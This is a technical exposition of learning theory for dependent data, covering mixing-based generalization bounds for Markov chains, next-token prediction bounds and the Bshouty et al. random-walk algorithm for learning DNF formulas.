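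The path contains about 2,000 fresh draws. For the same class and confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 0.048 with 2,000 independent examples and 0.007 with 100,000. Blocking gives the path an effective sample size of 106, about one-nineteenth of the number of fresh draws.

The even blocks, which serve as gaps, account for a factor of 2. They have their own bound, but combining it with the bound for the odd blocks does not improve accuracy. The other factor, about 9.4, is the average number of fresh draws in a block (470/50). Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's score, 0 to 1, so a block with nine fresh draws counts no more than a single example. Shorter blocks would give more blocks but also shorten the gaps. Below a block length of about 420, the replacement term alone exceeds 0.05 and the bound guarantees nothing.

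Much of this loss comes from the inequality, not the chain. A block's score averages several draws, so its variance is only about 0.19 times that of a single example, and each block is worth about five examples. An inequality that used the variance would recover most of that factor of five. It still could not make the path worth 2,000 examples, because the chain holds some draws much longer than others and the observed error gives those draws more weight. For any fixed rule, the variance of the observed error on the path is 2τ − 1 = 99 times what it would be for the same number of independent examples, so the whole path is worth about 1,010 examples. On a large state space, a learner that knew the chain behaved this way could delete the repeats and have all 2,000 draws.

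Thinning gives a slightly better bound here. Keeping every 470th example leaves 212 nearly independent ones, with about the same loss of confidence, and gives an accuracy of 0.15. The advantage of blocking is that its guarantee applies to a learner that uses every example.

Yu's theorems also cover sequences whose dependence decays much more slowly than a finite chain's. If β(k) falls slightly faster than k^(−s), observed frequencies converge to probabilities, uniformly over a VC class, at the rate m^(−s/(1+s)). *Reading Group* (Katsouris, 2022), a set of slides on Yu's proof that covers s below 1, gives the block length a as m^(1/(1+s)). For s = 1/2 and a million examples, there are 50 odd-numbered blocks of length 10,000 and the rate is 0.01, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for independent examples. Fifty independent examples would give an accuracy of only about 0.14. The rate is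 better because the variance of a block's score is of order a^(−s), here 1/100, so this calculation recovers the factor that Hoeffding's inequality lost.

A finite chain's dependence on its past decays exponentially, and researchers still use the blocking method with this rate of decay. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds β(k) by a constant times |λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. Its effective sample size is the number of blocks.

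### Gamarnik's bound and the number of states

A finite chain also has a spectral gap, and a bound can use it directly. Gamarnik (1999), in *Extension of the PAC Framework to Finite and Countable Markov Chains*, considered a learner that observes a Markov chain and has to find a target set from a class of finite VC dimension. Let t₀ be the number of independent examples that would be enough, λ₂ the second-largest eigenvalue, and |X| the number of states. For a random walk whose stationary distribution is uniform, he proved that a sample of order

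(t₀ / (1 − λ₂)) × log(t₀|X|/δ)

is enough.

Thinning gives a formula of the same form. For a reversible chain with uniform stationary distribution and no large negative eigenvalues, the distance from π after k steps is at most ½√|X| λ₂^k, whatever the starting state. The coupling's total failure probability is t₀ times this distance. Setting it equal to δ gives a gap of about (1/(1 − λ₂)) ln(t₀√|X|/(2δ)) steps, and the learner needs t₀ such gaps. The square root only halves the contribution of log|X| to the gap.

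The log|X| term increases the number of steps needed on the updating walk. The spectral gap is 1/n and there are 2^n states, so each independent example takes n ln(t₀2^n/δ) steps, or roughly 0.69n² for large n. Thinning with the coupon collector's argument takes n ln(nt₀/δ) steps per example, which is of order n log n for a fixed t₀ and δ. The table compares the two for t₀ = 1,000 and δ = 0.025, leaving out the constant factor in Gamarnik's theorem.

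| Bits n | Steps per example, coupon collector | Steps per example, Gamarnik's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 272 | 489 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 7,991 |
| 1,000 | 17,504 | 703,744 |

The two columns differ because of how a distance bound treats the faster eigenvalues. When the walk starts at a single string, all 2^n − 1 nontrivial parities contribute to its distance from the uniform distribution. With an eigenvalue of 1 − |S|/n for the parity on a set S of bits, this gives

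4d(t)² ≤ Σ (1 − |S|/n)^(2t),

with the sum over all nonempty sets S. Most sets contain about n/2 bits, and their contributions halve at every step. Only the n single-bit parities shrink at the slow rate 1 − 1/n. A bound that contains only λ₂ and |X| has to give all 2^n terms the slowest rate, as if every parity had a single bit. For n = 1,000, that crude version puts the mixing time at about 347,000 steps, while the full sum gives about 4,200.

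On other chains the logarithm is unavoidable if the learner needs nearly independent examples. If each state has at most three possible successors, the chain can reach at most 3^k states in k steps, so it needs on the order of log|X| steps to spread over the state space, even if its spectral gap is large.

With infinitely many states, log|X| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The worst-case mixing time may also be infinite. One example is a queue that grows by one customer with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise shrinks by one, or stays at zero if it is already empty. A queue of length n needs at least n steps to empty, and n can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of steps brings the chain close to its stationary distribution from every starting length.

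Gamarnik extended his results to chains with countably many states by using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a positive number V(x) to each state x and decreases on average when the chain is far from a small central set. For the queue, V(x) = 1.5^x works. When the queue is not empty, each step multiplies V by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7/1.5, or about 0.917, on average. The probability that a queue of length x has not emptied after t steps is therefore at most 1.5^x × 0.917^t. A queue of length 10 empties within 100 steps with probability at least 0.99. Once the queue is empty, its earlier length does not affect its future, so a bound on the time to empty leads to a bound on mixing. In that bound, V(x) at the starting state replaces the number of states used in the finite case.

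### Measuring complexity on the sample

All the bounds so far measure the richness of the class by a number, such as N or d, that is the same for every distribution. Mohri and Rostamizadeh combined Yu's blocks with a measure that depends on the data, Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class can fit random noise. Each point in the sample is given a sign, +1 or −1, by a fair coin toss. The Rademacher complexity is the correlation between these signs and the outputs of the rule that matches them best, averaged over all coin tosses.

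With probability at least 1 − δ, they proved, the true error of every rule is at most the sum of its observed error on the whole path, the class's complexity on μ points of the sample, and

3√(ln(4/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a).

The μ points are one from each odd block. This spacing is essential on a slow chain. Suppose the class contains every possible rule, and a path of 100,000 points from the resampling chain with τ = 50 has about 2,000 distinct examples, each repeated about 50 times. The class can fit any labels on those 2,000 examples. But if every point gets its own random sign, the signs on copies of the same example mostly cancel, and the best correlation is only about 0.1. The class would then wrongly appear almost unable to fit noise. With one point per block, nearly all the points are distinct, the correlation is about 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

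Measuring a class's complexity on the data helps when the distribution is simple but the class is large. The class of all rules on 1,000 states, for example, has VC dimension 1,000. If π is uniform, 106 independent points land mostly on different states, and the class can fit nearly any signs assigned to them. If π instead spreads almost all its weight evenly over five states, each gets about 21 points. The best rule then follows the majority sign in each state, and its correlation with random signs averages only about 0.17. A bound based on VC dimension would guarantee nothing from 106 examples in either case.

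Slow mixing still increases the number of examples the learner needs. With τ = 50, m = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and blocks of length 470, the last term of the bound is 0.48 before any complexity is added, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a yes-or-no label. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes nearly 13 million steps. When β(a) falls only as a^(−r), Mohri and Rostamizadeh's corollary for kernel classifiers, which are linear rules in a transformed space, gives convergence for r > 1. With r = 2, the slowest term in the corollary's bound shrinks like m^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples. They note that a tighter estimate of the kernel matrix's trace, which appears in the bound, would improve this.

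A learner can compute the complexity from the data but not β(a), which is seldom known. Karagulyan (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, proved a bound for finite chains that replaces the unknown mixing constant with an estimate from the path.

### What remains without a mixing rate

If β(k) tends to zero very slowly, the bounds may be uninformative at any realistic sample size, but observed frequencies may still eventually converge. Adams and Nobel trace how earlier authors weakened the conditions for this convergence. Yu's results give uniform convergence over a VC class when β(k) falls like k^(−r) for any r > 0. Peškir and Yukich extended this to coefficients that fall like 1/(log k)². Nobel and Dembo showed that it holds for every β-mixing process, however slowly it mixes. In 2010, Adams and Nobel proved it for ergodic sequences without any mixing condition.

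Without mixing, they could not compare the sequence with an independent one, so they proved the contrapositive. They showed that if the frequencies of the sets in a class fail to converge uniformly, then for every L the class can label some set of L points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. The argument requires only that each set's frequency converges, which the ergodic theorem guarantees without giving a rate. Their theorem is restricted to countable classes, but this excludes few of the classes that people use. For example, it also covers the class of all intervals, because intervals with rational endpoints approximate them closely enough.

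Eleven years earlier, Nobel (1999) had proved a result that seems to contradict this. *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* shows that no procedure can learn to classify consistently from every stationary ergodic process with yes-or-no labels. The same holds for regression, where the learner estimates the average label at each input, even if inputs and labels all lie between 0 and 1. Nobel reduced the question to one about densities. *On Density Estimation from Ergodic Processes* (Adams and Nobel, 1998) had already shown that no procedure consistently estimates the density of a single observation for every stationary ergodic process where that density exists.

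The two results are compatible because the learner has a different goal in each. In the 2010 theorem the class is fixed in advance, and the learner only has to do as well as the best rule in it. In Nobel's theorem the learner has to approach the best of all possible rules, whatever the process, so it must consider richer classes as its sample grows. With independent examples, the learner can use convergence bounds to decide how fast to enlarge the class. For ergodic processes no such bounds exist, so any fixed schedule for enlarging the class is too fast for some of them.

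*Regression Estimation from an Individual Stable Sequence* (Morvai, Kulkarni and Nobel, 1999) shows how such a learner fails. Its sequences are not random, and they need only satisfy the condition that the frequency of inputs and the average label converge in every interval, as they do with probability one on paths of ergodic processes. For each k, the rule h_k divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into 2^k equal stripes and labels them alternately 1 and 0. Suppose a procedure learns each h_k when all the labels follow it. The construction gives the procedure evenly spread inputs with labels from h₁ until its estimate is close to h₁, then switches to labels from h₂. The finitely many earlier examples cannot affect the limit, so the estimate must eventually come close to h₂. The construction then switches to h₃ and continues in this way forever.

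The result is a single sequence whose stripes get finer and finer, so the average label in any interval tends to 1/2. The correct answer is the constant 1/2, but the procedure's estimates move from one striped pattern to the next and never converge. Relying on the pattern at each stage would be justified if the examples were independent, because stripes are very unlikely to fit thousands of independent examples by chance.

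The set of all striped rules has infinite VC dimension because h_k labels each input by its kth binary digit, and one can choose the digits of any number of points so that every labelling occurs. With only the first K rules, the dimension is finite and the 2010 theorem applies to any stationary ergodic process. A procedure given by Morvai and colleagues is also consistent for all their sequences if the learner has an upper bound on how much the true function varies. Since h_k changes value 2^k − 1 times, a bound of 100 excludes every rule from the seventh on.

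Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007), in *Learning from dependent observations*, obtained the same division for support vector machines. These algorithms fit functions from a very large class and use a regularization parameter to penalize complicated ones. For every process whose observed frequencies converge, some sequence of parameter values makes the algorithm consistent. By Nobel's theorem, however, that sequence must depend on the process, and the learner cannot find it from the data. If the process satisfies a polynomial mixing condition, the learner can choose the sequence in advance. For rich classes, a mixing rate therefore determines how complicated a rule the learner can safely fit, in addition to predicting the sample size.

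### Contraction instead of mixing

Some chains never mix, even though the effect of the starting state shrinks toward zero. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1, and at each step replace it by x/2 or (x + 1)/2 with equal probability. The stationary distribution is uniform. Each step puts a new random bit in front of the binary digits of x, so the present state contains the whole past. The mixing coefficient β(a) therefore equals 1 for every a, and blocking gives no useful bound. But if two copies of the chain start at different points and use the same random bits, the distance between them halves at each step, and after 20 steps they are within a millionth of each other.

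Sandrić (2025), in *Rademacher Learning Rates for Iterated Random Functions*, studies, under two assumptions, Markov chains in which each new state is a function F of the present state and a fresh random input.

- Applying F with the same random input to two states multiplies their distance, on average, by at most a factor ℓ_F < 1.
- The loss of every rule is bounded, and it changes by at most a constant ℓ_H times the distance when the example changes.

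The chain need not be able to reach every state from every other, and it may be periodic. Let the learner pick a rule whose average loss on n examples is within ε of the smallest. If the chain starts from its stationary distribution, his theorem places the learner's expected loss within 4R + 4ε of the best in the class, where R is the class's Rademacher complexity, with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−2ε²n(1 − ℓ_F)²/ℓ_H²).

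A different starting distribution adds a term that shrinks like ℓ_F^n. For the halving chain with ℓ_H = 1, the exponent is the same as for n/4 independent examples.

The condition on the loss excludes ordinary yes-or-no rules on this chain, because the loss can jump from 0 to 1 between two arbitrarily close inputs on opposite sides of a threshold. Smooth losses, such as those for predicting a number, satisfy the condition.

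Sandrić measures the complexity term R along the path itself, and on a slow chain repeated examples make it too small. If the distance between any two different states is 1, the resampling chain satisfies both assumptions with ℓ_F = 1 − 1/τ and ℓ_H = 1. Let π be uniform on 10¹² states, let every correct label be 0, and let the class contain all rules. After 10 million steps with τ = 50, the learner has seen at most about 200,000 states. A rule that is right on those states and wrong on all others fits the sample perfectly and has an error of nearly 1. But R along the path is only about 0.05, so with ε = 0.02 the theorem would place the error below 0.28 with probability 0.92. The theorem therefore cannot hold as stated for every chain that meets its assumptions. The usual argument that introduces Rademacher complexity swaps single examples with fresh ones, which requires independence. Measuring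 the complexity on widely spaced points, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh do, avoids this problem.

The exponential part of the bound holds for a single fixed rule, and summing it over the rules extends it to a finite class. It is weak on the resampling chain because the factor (1 − ℓ_F)² equals 1/τ² there. With 100,000 steps and τ = 50, it gives 40 effective examples, fewer than the 106 from blocking.

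### Next-token prediction

Developers train language models on next-token prediction. The model takes the last ρ tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) as context and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Consecutive examples are dependent because the tokens in a text depend on one another and because the examples' contexts overlap.

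Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. They assume N independent trajectories of T tokens each, from a Markov process with finite memory over a dictionary of d tokens. They also assume that the model's raw scores for the tokens lie between −B and B. The process itself may lie outside the class of models. Their first bound on the gap is

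(2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d) × √(τ_min I / (2NT)).

Here I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, which measures how much information the model contains about that data. It replaces the VC dimension, so the bound depends on the algorithm as well as the class. τ_min is a version of the mixing time and divides the total number of tokens NT, as t_mix does in the earlier bounds. The bound includes the factor 1 + 2ρ because changing one token affects the loss on that token and on up to ρ later ones.

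A second bound removes the context length from the leading factor. It treats the last ρ tokens together as a single state and uses the mixing quantity of that longer state, τ̃_min, in place of τ_min:

(2B + ln d) × √(τ̃_min I / (2NT)).

If the tokens are independent, τ_min is 4. The longer state becomes independent of its past only after ρ steps, when all its tokens are new, so τ̃_min is 4ρ. With B = 5, d = 1,000 and ρ = 8, the first bound is 250√(I/NT) and the second is 68√(I/NT). Even the second bound is loose, since a model that retained 1,000 nats (about 1,440 bits) of information about its training data would need about 460 million tokens to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

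The second version is also safer when the process has a long memory. Suppose every token copies the one two places before it. Neighbouring tokens are then independent, and τ_min, computed from single tokens, is 4. The first bound would shrink as the trajectory grew, although every token after the first two is a repeat. The latest pair of tokens always depends on the first pair, so τ̃_min is infinite and the second bound correctly gives no guarantee.

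For deterministic algorithms with real-valued parameters, I may be infinite. Kavian and colleagues therefore also prove a version that replaces I with the smallest amount of information needed to describe a model with nearly the same gap.

They ran experiments on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and on ETTh2, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. On both, longer contexts could lower training and test loss, but they usually lowered training loss more, which widened the gap between the two. On ETTh2, contexts longer than about 24 hours gave no statistically supported improvement on new data. The widening gap agrees with the bounds in direction, but the experiments do not test whether it grows with ρ at the rate either formula gives.

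## Learning Boolean functions from a random walk, 1994 to 2005

Every bound so far holds for any chain with a given rate of mixing or contraction, so correlation between examples can only make these bounds worse. A learner that knows exactly how its chain moves, as in the bit-flipping walk, may be able to use the correlation.

*Exploiting Random Walks for Learning* (Bartlett, Fischer and Höffgen, 1994) introduced what later authors call the random walk model. In this model, the learner gets its examples from a random walk and must find a rule with low error under the uniform distribution.

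Bartlett and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that exactly identify the target rule when it belongs to any of three classes. The first is threshold functions with 0/1 weights, which are true when at least k bits of some chosen set are 1. The second is two-term DNF formulas, which are ORs of two terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. The third is parities of two monotone conjunctions, which are true when exactly one of two ANDs of unnegated variables is true.

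All three algorithms are proper, meaning that they output a rule from the class they are learning. According to Elbaz and colleagues, nobody had proper algorithms for learning these classes from independent uniform examples. For arbitrary distributions, proper learning is probably infeasible. Servedio (2025) recounts in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn the threshold functions unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large family of problems that most researchers consider intractable. If NP ≠ RP, a fast algorithm that must output a DNF formula with some fixed number of terms also cannot do much better than guessing on two-term DNF.

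### What one flipped bit reveals

A learner with membership queries can ask for the label of any input it chooses. The walk provides a limited version of this, because at every step the learner sees the labels of two strings that differ in one random bit. If the label changes, the rule must depend on that bit, but if the label stays the same, the bit may still matter at other strings.

Suppose a 20-bit string has label 1 when at least three of five relevant bits are 1. Flipping one of these five bits changes the label only if exactly two of the other four are 1, which has probability 6/16. Any given relevant bit therefore flips and changes the label on about one step in 53. After the learner has found all five, it can find the threshold by counting how many of them are 1 just after the label changes from 0 to 1.

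Label changes can also be very rare. If the label is 1 only when all 20 bits are 1, the walk takes about a million steps to reach a positive string. Until then, a learner that predicts 0 makes no mistakes, and its rule has an error of about one in a million. Bartlett and colleagues designed their algorithms for on-line prediction, where a learner is usually judged by the number of mistakes it makes.

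The parity of two conjunctions, such as "exactly one of (x₁ AND x₂) and (x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅) is true", shows how flips can separate the parts of a rule. Flipping bit 1 doesn't affect the second conjunction, so the label changes exactly when the first conjunction does, which happens when bit 2 is 1. The learner collects the strings at which flipping bit 1 changed the label and looks for other bits that are 1 in all of them. Bit 2 is always 1, while each of the remaining 18 bits is 1 in about half of the strings. After 12 such strings, far enough apart on the walk to be nearly independent, the probability that any of the 18 bits is still 1 in all of them is at most 18/2¹², or about 0.4%. Valiant's method for learning a single conjunction also eliminates variables like this. With independent examples, the learner cannot isolate the first conjunction this way because it never sees the second one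 held fixed.

The same idea works for any rule that depends on only k of the n bits. Each of those k bits changes the label for at least one setting of the other k − 1, so flipping it in a uniformly random string changes the label with probability at least 2^(−(k−1)). With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the walk flips a given relevant bit and changes the label at least about once in 512,000 steps on average, and about four million steps are enough to find all ten with high probability. The learner can then record the label for each of the 1,024 settings of those bits.

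A learner with queries is much faster still. It starts with two strings that have different labels and repeatedly changes half of the positions where they differ, which leads it to a relevant bit in about ten queries. With independent uniform examples, trying every set of ten bits means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. According to Servedio, the fastest algorithm, by Gregory Valiant, runs in time about n^(0.6k), or 10¹⁸ here. Servedio also points out that a DNF formula of polynomial size can express any rule on log n bits. A polynomial-time algorithm for learning DNF from independent examples would therefore have to solve this problem too.

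### Parities, with and without noise

A parity function labels an example 1 when an odd number of the bits in a set S are 1. Flipping a bit changes the label exactly when the bit is in S, so the learner knows S once the walk has flipped all n bits. By the coupon collector's argument, this happens within n ln(n/δ) steps with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 bits and δ = 0.01, that is about 152 steps.

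Without noise, independent examples are just as easy to use. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, one for each bit, which record whether that bit belongs to S. The learner solves the system by Gaussian elimination. The probability that m random equations fail to determine the solution is at most 2^(n−m), so 27 independent examples suffice for 20 bits and the same δ. The learner on the walk needs more examples because each new string is nearly identical to the previous one.

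Noise reverses the comparison. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The learner on the walk compares the two labels before and after a flip. If the flipped bit is outside S, the labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2η(1 − η). If the bit is in S, they differ with probability 1 − 2η(1 − η). For η = 0.1 these are 0.18 and 0.82. The learner puts a bit in its set if the label changed on more than half of that bit's flips. To keep the votes independent, it uses only every other step, so that no two votes share a noisy label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most

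e^(−r(1−2η)⁴/2).

With η = 0.1, 41 votes per bit reduce the bound on the probability of misjudging a given bit to about 0.0002. For 20 bits, 3,000 steps give every bit enough votes, and the learner finds S with probability at least 0.99. For 1,000 bits, 60 votes per bit and about 220,000 steps are enough. For a fixed noise rate, the number of steps grows like n log n, and the learner essentially only has to count votes.

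Gaussian elimination fails on noisy labels because it adds many equations together, and each wrong label can make the result wrong. To find out whether bit i is in S, a learner with independent examples needs a group of strings whose sum modulo 2 has a 1 only in position i. Apart from noise, the sum of their labels gives the answer. If the group has L examples, the sum is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2η)^L)/2. Every step of the walk provides such a group with L = 2, while pairs of independent strings seldom have this property. By a counting argument, the smallest such group among a million independent 1,000-bit strings has about 66 strings. With η = 0.1, the sum of 66 labels is right with probability 0.5000002, so the learner would need about six trillion groups to detect the difference from chance, and a way to find them.

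A learner also cannot approach the answer gradually, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. A candidate set that is wrong about a single bit therefore fits the data no better than a random guess.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman developed the best known algorithm for learning noisy parity from independent examples, which takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for any constant noise rate below 1/2. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, explains that the algorithm finds nearly exponentially many long groups of examples because short ones do not exist. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the running time for n = 1,000 would be about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

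The bound was still the benchmark in 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as far faster than brute force but still far from polynomial, and Bangachev's October note mentions no faster method for this setting. A hardness proof in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Nobody has proved that assumption, so the random walk's advantage here is established only over known algorithms.

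### Fourier coefficients of a DNF formula

Comparing labels before and after a flip is enough to learn parities, but in a large DNF formula one term can change without changing the label, because another term is still true. In 2003 Bshouty and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning DNF in the random walk model, and they published the journal version in 2005. The algorithm uses Fourier analysis, which represents a Boolean function as a weighted sum of parities.

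Write true as −1 and false as +1, for both the bits and the function, and write χ_S(x) for the parity of x on the set S, the product of its bits there. The parity of the empty set is always 1. Every function f on n-bit strings is then a sum

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x)

over all sets S of positions. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over uniformly random strings, so it is the correlation between the function and that parity. For instance, x₁ AND x₂ equals ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. When both bits are −1 the sum is −1, and otherwise it is +1. The squares of the coefficients of a function with values ±1 always add up to 1, a fact known as Parseval's identity.

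A parity with a large coefficient is useful by itself because it predicts f better than chance. Every DNF formula has such a parity. Let p be the probability that an s-term formula is true. The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f, which is 1 − 2p. If p is large, a single term gives the bound instead. Some term is true with probability at least p/s. Written as a function that is 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise, a term is an average of parities on subsets of its variables, some with a minus sign. For example, x₁ AND x₂ is (1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)/4. Since f is −1 whenever the term is true, the average of f times the term is at most −p/s, so at least one of those parities has a correlation with f of at least p/s in absolute value. The larger of 1 − 2p and p/s is smallest when the two are equal, at 1/(2s + 1), so some coefficient is always at least that large in absolute value.

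By the same argument, the parity involves few bits. A term with t variables is true on a 2^(−t) fraction of all strings, so a term that is true with probability at least 1/(2s + 1) has at most log₂(2s + 1) variables. A DNF formula with 64 terms therefore has a coefficient of size at least 1/129 on a set of at most 7 bits.

Independent examples are enough to estimate any one coefficient, so the hard part is finding the right set. With 1,000 bits there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ sets of size 7. Searching through all small sets takes time n^(O(log s)), which for polynomial-size DNF is close to the best running time achieved from independent uniform examples. Servedio gives n^(O(log(n/ε))) as the record, and in February 2026 *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* still listed efficient classical algorithms under the uniform distribution only for learners with membership queries.

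### A sum that guides the search

With membership queries, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour had found large coefficients by a search that adds one position at a time. It abandons a branch when the squared coefficients in that branch add up to too little. Bshouty and colleagues search in a similar way, but use a sum that a learner can estimate from a random walk. For a set I of positions and a constant ρ between 0 and 1, they define

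T(I) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain I. Adding a position to I removes terms from the sum, so T can only go down. If S is a set of at most ℓ bits with f̂(S)² ≥ θ, then T(I) is at least ρ^ℓ θ for every subset I of S. The search can therefore build S one bit at a time without ever passing through a set with a small value of T.

The coefficients themselves would not guide the search in this way. For the parity of bits 1 and 2, only {1, 2} has a nonzero coefficient, so a search that extended only sets with large coefficients would stop at once. T({1}), however, is positive because it includes the contribution of {1, 2}.

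### Estimating the sum from pairs on the walk

The learner estimates T(I) from pairs of strings that are a random number of steps apart on the walk. For each pair, it takes a nearly uniform string x, draws M from the Poisson distribution with mean (n/2) ln(1/ρ), and lets y be the string that the walk reaches M steps later. For 20 bits and ρ = 1/2, the mean is about 7 steps.

When the number of steps is Poisson, the numbers of flips of the bits are independent Poisson variables, each with mean ½ ln(1/ρ). A bit has the same value in x and y if it has flipped an even number of times. The probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number is e^(−ln(1/ρ)) = ρ, so the average of x_i y_i is ρ. Because the bits are independent, the average of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) is ρ^|S|. For two different sets S and U, the average of χ_S(x)χ_U(y) is 0, because flipping a bit that is in only one of the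 sets in both x and y changes the sign of the product but not the probability of the pair.

Expanding f(x) and f(y) into parities therefore leaves

average of f(x)f(y) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)² = T(∅).

For other sets I, the learner has to remove the contribution of every S that does not contain I. It picks a random subset R of I by including each position with probability 1/(1 + ρ). Then it averages

(−1)^|I∖R| χ_R(x) χ_R(y) f(x) f(y),

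where I∖R is the set of positions it left out. Bshouty and colleagues prove that this average is (1/ρ − 1)^|I| T(I). With ρ = 1/2 the factor in front is 1, so the average is T(I) itself.

When I is a single position {i} and ρ = 1/2, the learner takes R = {i} with probability 2/3 and multiplies by x_i y_i. Otherwise R is empty and it multiplies by −1. Multiplying by x_i y_i removes i from each set S that contains it and adds i to each set that does not, so the factor ρ^|S| doubles for sets that contain i and halves for the others. On average, a set S that contains i therefore contributes (2/3) × 2 − 1/3 = 1 times ρ^|S| f̂(S)², while the terms for a set without i cancel, since (2/3) × ½ − 1/3 = 0.

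### The search, traced on a parity of two bits

The search starts at the empty set and moves up one layer at a time, where layer j contains the sets of j positions. At each set I, it estimates T(I) to within ρ^ℓ θ/3. If the estimate is at least 2ρ^ℓ θ/3 and I has fewer than ℓ positions, the search extends I to every set formed by adding one position. In the final version of the proof, these margins guarantee that the search never drops a subset of a set it is looking for, and that every set it extends has a T(I) of at least ρ^ℓ θ/3. The search also estimates f̂(I)² directly from the examples and lists I if the estimate is at least θ/2.

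If the target f is the parity of bits 1 and 2 among 20 bits, its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is f̂({1, 2}) = 1. With ρ = 1/2, ℓ = 2 and θ = 1, T(I) is 1/4 for the four subsets of {1, 2} and 0 for every other set. The learner estimates T to within 1/12 and extends a set if the estimate is at least 1/6.

| Layer | Sets tested | Sets that pass | True value of T for those sets |
|---|---|---|---|
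| 0 | ∅ | ∅ | 1/4 |
| 1 | 20 single bits | {1}, {2} | 1/4 |
| 2 | 37 pairs that include bit 1 or bit 2 | {1, 2} | 1/4 |

The search tests 58 of the 211 sets with at most two bits. The direct estimates of f̂(I)² are near 0 for ∅, {1} and {2} and near 1 for {1, 2}, so {1, 2} is the only set on the list. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01, about 2,700 pairs are enough for all the estimates. If the learner waits 310 steps between pairs to make them nearly independent, it needs almost 900,000 steps of the updating walk. Reading the parity directly from label changes takes 152 steps, so the general method uses far more steps than this target requires.

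The number of surviving sets in each layer has an upper bound that does not depend on n. Summing T(I) over all sets I in layer j counts each S once for every subset of size j, and for ρ = 1/2 the total is at most 2 in every layer. So at most 6 × 2^ℓ/θ sets per layer can have T(I) ≥ ρ^ℓ θ/3. For the 64-term formula, where ℓ = 7 and θ = 1/129², this is at most about 13 million sets per layer. Each surviving set has up to n extensions to test.

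The amount of data is polynomial too, but large. For the same formula, the estimates of T must be accurate to within about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes on the order of 10¹⁵ pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly like s⁶, because it is proportional to the square of 2^ℓ/θ, where 2^ℓ is proportional to s and 1/θ to s². Although the algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is far from practical at this size.

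### From one parity to an accurate rule

One parity with correlation 1/129 agrees with the target on 50.4% of strings. Boosting combines many such weak rules into one accurate rule. Jeffrey Jackson had combined boosting with Kushilevitz and Mansour's search to learn DNF from membership queries, and Bshouty and colleagues use his method but replace that search with their own.

The learner works in rounds. After finding a parity, it gives more weight to the strings that the parities found so far tend to get wrong, then looks for a parity that correlates with the target under the new weights. Some parity always has a correlation of at least 1/(2s + 1), because the argument for a large coefficient holds under any weighting of the strings. The boosting method limits the weight of any string to a polynomial in 1/ε times the average. This keeps the parity short, because the strings that satisfy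 a term can then have a noticeable share of the weight only if they are a noticeable share of all strings, which requires the term to be short.

In later rounds, the search works on the function w(x)f(x), where w(x) is the weight of x. The learner can calculate w(x) for every string it meets on the walk, so it only has to replace f(x)f(y) with w(x)f(x)w(y)f(y) in its averages. Because the values are larger than 1, the estimates need more pairs, but still only polynomially many. The final prediction is a majority vote of the parities, each with a plus or minus sign. This output is not a DNF formula, so the algorithm is not proper, unlike those of Bartlett and colleagues.

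Bshouty and colleagues proved that a learner in the random walk model can learn any s-term DNF formula on n variables to error ε with probability 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n, s, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The result also covers decision trees, since a tree with s nodes is equivalent to a DNF formula with at most s terms. They describe their algorithm as the first efficient one for such expressive classes in a natural model where the learner has no influence over the examples.

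The algorithm also tolerates random label noise at any rate η below 1/2. A wrong label reverses the sign of f(x), so noise multiplies the average of f(x)f(y) by (1 − 2η)², except for the rare pairs with M = 0, where the learner already knows the product is 1. The learner divides by this factor to correct the average. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.64, and the same accuracy takes about 2.4 times as many pairs. Bshouty and colleagues state that noise slows the whole algorithm by a factor polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η).

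### A lower bound on the length of the walk

The walk makes DNF easier to compute from data, but it still reveals information slowly. Bshouty and colleagues proved that any algorithm for s-term DNF in this model needs on the order of

sn / log s

examples. The proof considers rules that depend only on the first log₂ s bits. These bits have s possible settings, and every rule on them has a DNF formula with at most s terms. If the target is a random rule of this kind, the learner can only guess on the settings it has not seen. A walk of sn/(24 log₂ s) steps flips one of the relevant bits only s/24 times on average, and with probability at least 0.99 it visits at most s/4 of the settings. The learner's error is then very likely to be at least 1/4.

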